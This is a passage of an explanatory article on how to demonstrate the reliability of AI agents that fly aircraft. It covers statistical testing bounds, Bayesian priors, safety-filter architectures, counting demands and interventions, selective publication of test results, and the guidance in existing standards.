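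Redundancy does not avoid the problem. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in 3 billion hours. But if the teams made similar mistakes, two versions might fail together once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

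By this argument, a few dozen clean flights, or even a few thousand, should not be treated as evidence that an agent could meet civil aviation's strictest targets. The argument doesn't rule out test flights, because a test range with a safety pilot can accept a much higher failure rate than an airline can.

### Replies from prior evidence, proofs and simulation

Bayesian methods let assessors combine flight hours with earlier evidence, such as experience with similar systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and then derive the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with those beliefs.

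For example, suppose assessors are already 90 percent confident that an aircraft has no more than one accident per million hours. They want to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no more than one per 100,000. Their confidence must rise from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1. In the worst case, the true rate is either exactly one per million hours or just above one per 100,000. The required number of accident-free hours is then

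T = ln(19/9) / (0.00001 − 0.000001) ≈ 83,000.

This is just over a quarter of the 300,000 hours needed without prior evidence. The reduction depends on the initial 90 percent, which is hard to justify for a network that nobody can inspect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives a case in which no amount of later success restores the assessor's confidence after one failure.

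Proofs help most with the safety system, because it can be simple enough to analyze. Littlewood and Rushby developed an argument for systems with one complex channel and one channel simple enough that it may have no faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that this architecture leads to a formula engineers can calculate easily. In its basic form, the system's chance of failure is at most the complex channel's chance of failure multiplied by the chance that the simple channel contains any fault.

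If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and assessors put the chance of a fault in the simple channel at 1 percent, multiplying the two gives one failure of both channels in 100,000 demands. The multiplication is valid because the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, whatever situation the complex channel faces. But the formula covers only design faults, and a wrong altitude reading could make both channels fail even if neither had a design fault.

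Simulation can supply the hours. Butler and Finelli doubted that testers could run real-time software much faster than it runs in service, but 1,000 computers each simulating flight at 1,000 times normal speed would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. The accuracy of the simulation then becomes the main limit. If it leaves out a sensor fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours, no number of simulated hours will reveal it.

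Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but still not the highest levels.

### Counting demands instead of flights

A flight tests a safety system only if it includes a *demand*, a situation in which the system needs to act. If the system handles all of d demands correctly, the bound on its failure rate per demand is 1 − 0.05^(1/d). With no demands, the record is compatible with any failure rate, even 100 percent. Twenty-one flights without a safety trip would therefore be no evidence that the trips work, but they would be some evidence that the system seldom trips without reason.

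Pilots deliberately tried to break Guardrails' limits at 14 test points, which is more than many agents might do in months of normal flying. If these had been 14 random demands, all handled correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 19 percent. That figure does not predict performance in service, because the team chose the test points to be difficult. The attempts were more useful for exposing problems that quiet flights would not have revealed, including small overshoots of the load limit.

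The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends two ways to find such weaknesses. In boundary testing, engineers search simulations for conditions where a small change has a large effect on behavior, then use the results to choose live tests. In failure path testing, they introduce faults such as invalid inputs or a lost network connection and check whether the system recovers.

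Counting demands also gives the best statistical case for runtime assurance. The chance of an accident on a flight is roughly the chance of a demand multiplied by the chance that the safety system misses it. About 300 flights without a demand would show that the agent causes one on no more than 1 percent of flights. About 3,000 staged demands, all handled correctly, would show that the safety system misses no more than one in 1,000. Together, these results would imply at most one accident in 100,000 flights, with at least 90 percent confidence. Showing the same accident rate directly, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 300,000 flights.

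Testing with staged demands works only if they resemble the ones the agent will cause. A filter that handles every staged demand when its position data are accurate may miss far more than one in 1,000 when the data are wrong.

### Scripted encounters and narrow conditions

Repeating one head-on encounter 100 times shows how much the results of that encounter vary. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that such repetition does not characterize a system across all the conditions it could meet, and estimates that those conditions could easily run to billions or trillions of combinations.

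A helicopter program shows how much results can depend on the test script. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, examines flights of a UH-1 whose software chose its own landing sites. Under controlled conditions, the software completed a task that the Navy and Marine Corps reserve for qualified pilots. But it lacked the judgment a pilot would use when it met conditions its developers had not anticipated, such as unfamiliar types of obstacle or several malfunctions at once.

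The flights also left parts of the task untested. Every landing zone allowed the helicopter a power margin of more than 5 percent, and none required a complicated escape route. A clean record at those sites is no evidence that the software would reject a landing zone for lack of power.

Test points flown close together are also not fully independent, because they share weather, crew and equipment. Salako and Muhammad calculated that when assessors doubt that trials are independent, their worst-case confidence in the software rises at first and then falls towards zero as failure-free trials accumulate. A very long run without failures may reflect good software or conditions that have stayed easy.

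When an aircraft moves to new conditions, its earlier record may still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes counting a fraction of the earlier experience instead of accepting or discarding all of it. Assessors still have to justify the fraction. At 30 percent, 1,000 hours on a test range would count as 300 hours elsewhere.

### Selective announcements

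Public accounts of the AI-flown jets seldom include the number of interventions, and companies are more likely to announce a success than a disappointing result. If ten teams each fly a test campaign with a 30 percent chance of ending without an incident, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one team will have a clean record. If teams announce only clean campaigns, readers will see only perfect records, even though most campaigns probably had an incident.

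NASA's reports on ICAROUS are more useful than the announcements about the X-62A, even though the results look worse. The Langley team published its losses of separation along with the settings and distances, so readers can look for the causes themselves.

Militaries have good reasons to keep some results secret. A missile evasion rate, for example, could help an opponent. The number of times an agent exceeded a speed or load limit would probably reveal much less.

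### What a useful public record would contain

A fuller record would help with what Hobbs and colleagues call the "trust gap", in which engineers need more testing before they can trust a system but do not trust it enough to test it extensively. The table shows a possible record for one test campaign, with invented numbers.

| Entry | Example | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | Agent 5, safety filter 2 | Which flights they can count together |
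| Hours under the agent's control | 200 | How much experience the other figures represent |
| Demands | 40 | The agent needed correcting about once every 5 hours |
| Interventions | 44 | 38 were necessary and 6 were false |
| Missed interventions | 2 | The filter missed 5 percent of demands, and the true rate could be as high as 15 percent |
| False interventions | 6 | The filter interfered needlessly about once every 33 hours |

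In this example, the agent is far from safe on its own and the filter is not yet reliable. The team may still have run the campaign safely if the safety pilot handled both missed interventions, so the record would also need to include pilot takeovers, injuries, damage and the conditions of each flight.

It can be difficult to tell whether an intervention was necessary, because once a filter turns an aircraft away from a fence, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing the missing outcome from data logged before the intervention. If the agent's network is fixed, engineers could run it in simulation from the moment of the intervention, but the result would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

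Missed and false interventions also need separate counts. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, safety software for a self-driving car fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who considers the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain confidence. An assessor who ignores it would accept roughly a thousandth as many, and could trust the software much too soon.

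### What published guidance asks for

Existing guidance covers parts of such a record. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, cite a recommendation for products with a service history. For two high levels of safety, it calls for a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly proposes that a reliability claim about a language model should identify the version, the conditions of use, and the changes that would require a new assessment.

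Safety standards differ on the use of statistics to assess software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest reliability. Aviation's DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

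The Department of Defense guidebook comes closest to recommending collection of the data in the table. Its section on runtime assurance recommends recording performance, events and anomalies for analysis after each mission, but does not list demands, missed interventions and false interventions as separate counts. Another section suggests tracking major and minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time. The guidebook also recommends reliability growth curves, though it warns that most of these models ignore changes in the environment. Butler and Finelli found this method inadequate for the highest reliability targets.

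The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets firmer rules for operational testing, which evaluates whether a system suits its military mission. Testers must track versions of the data and models, document unexpected outcomes, and identify how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. The manual does not require them to count demands or interventions. It also excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature, so it does not cover agents like those Shield AI trained for the X-62A.
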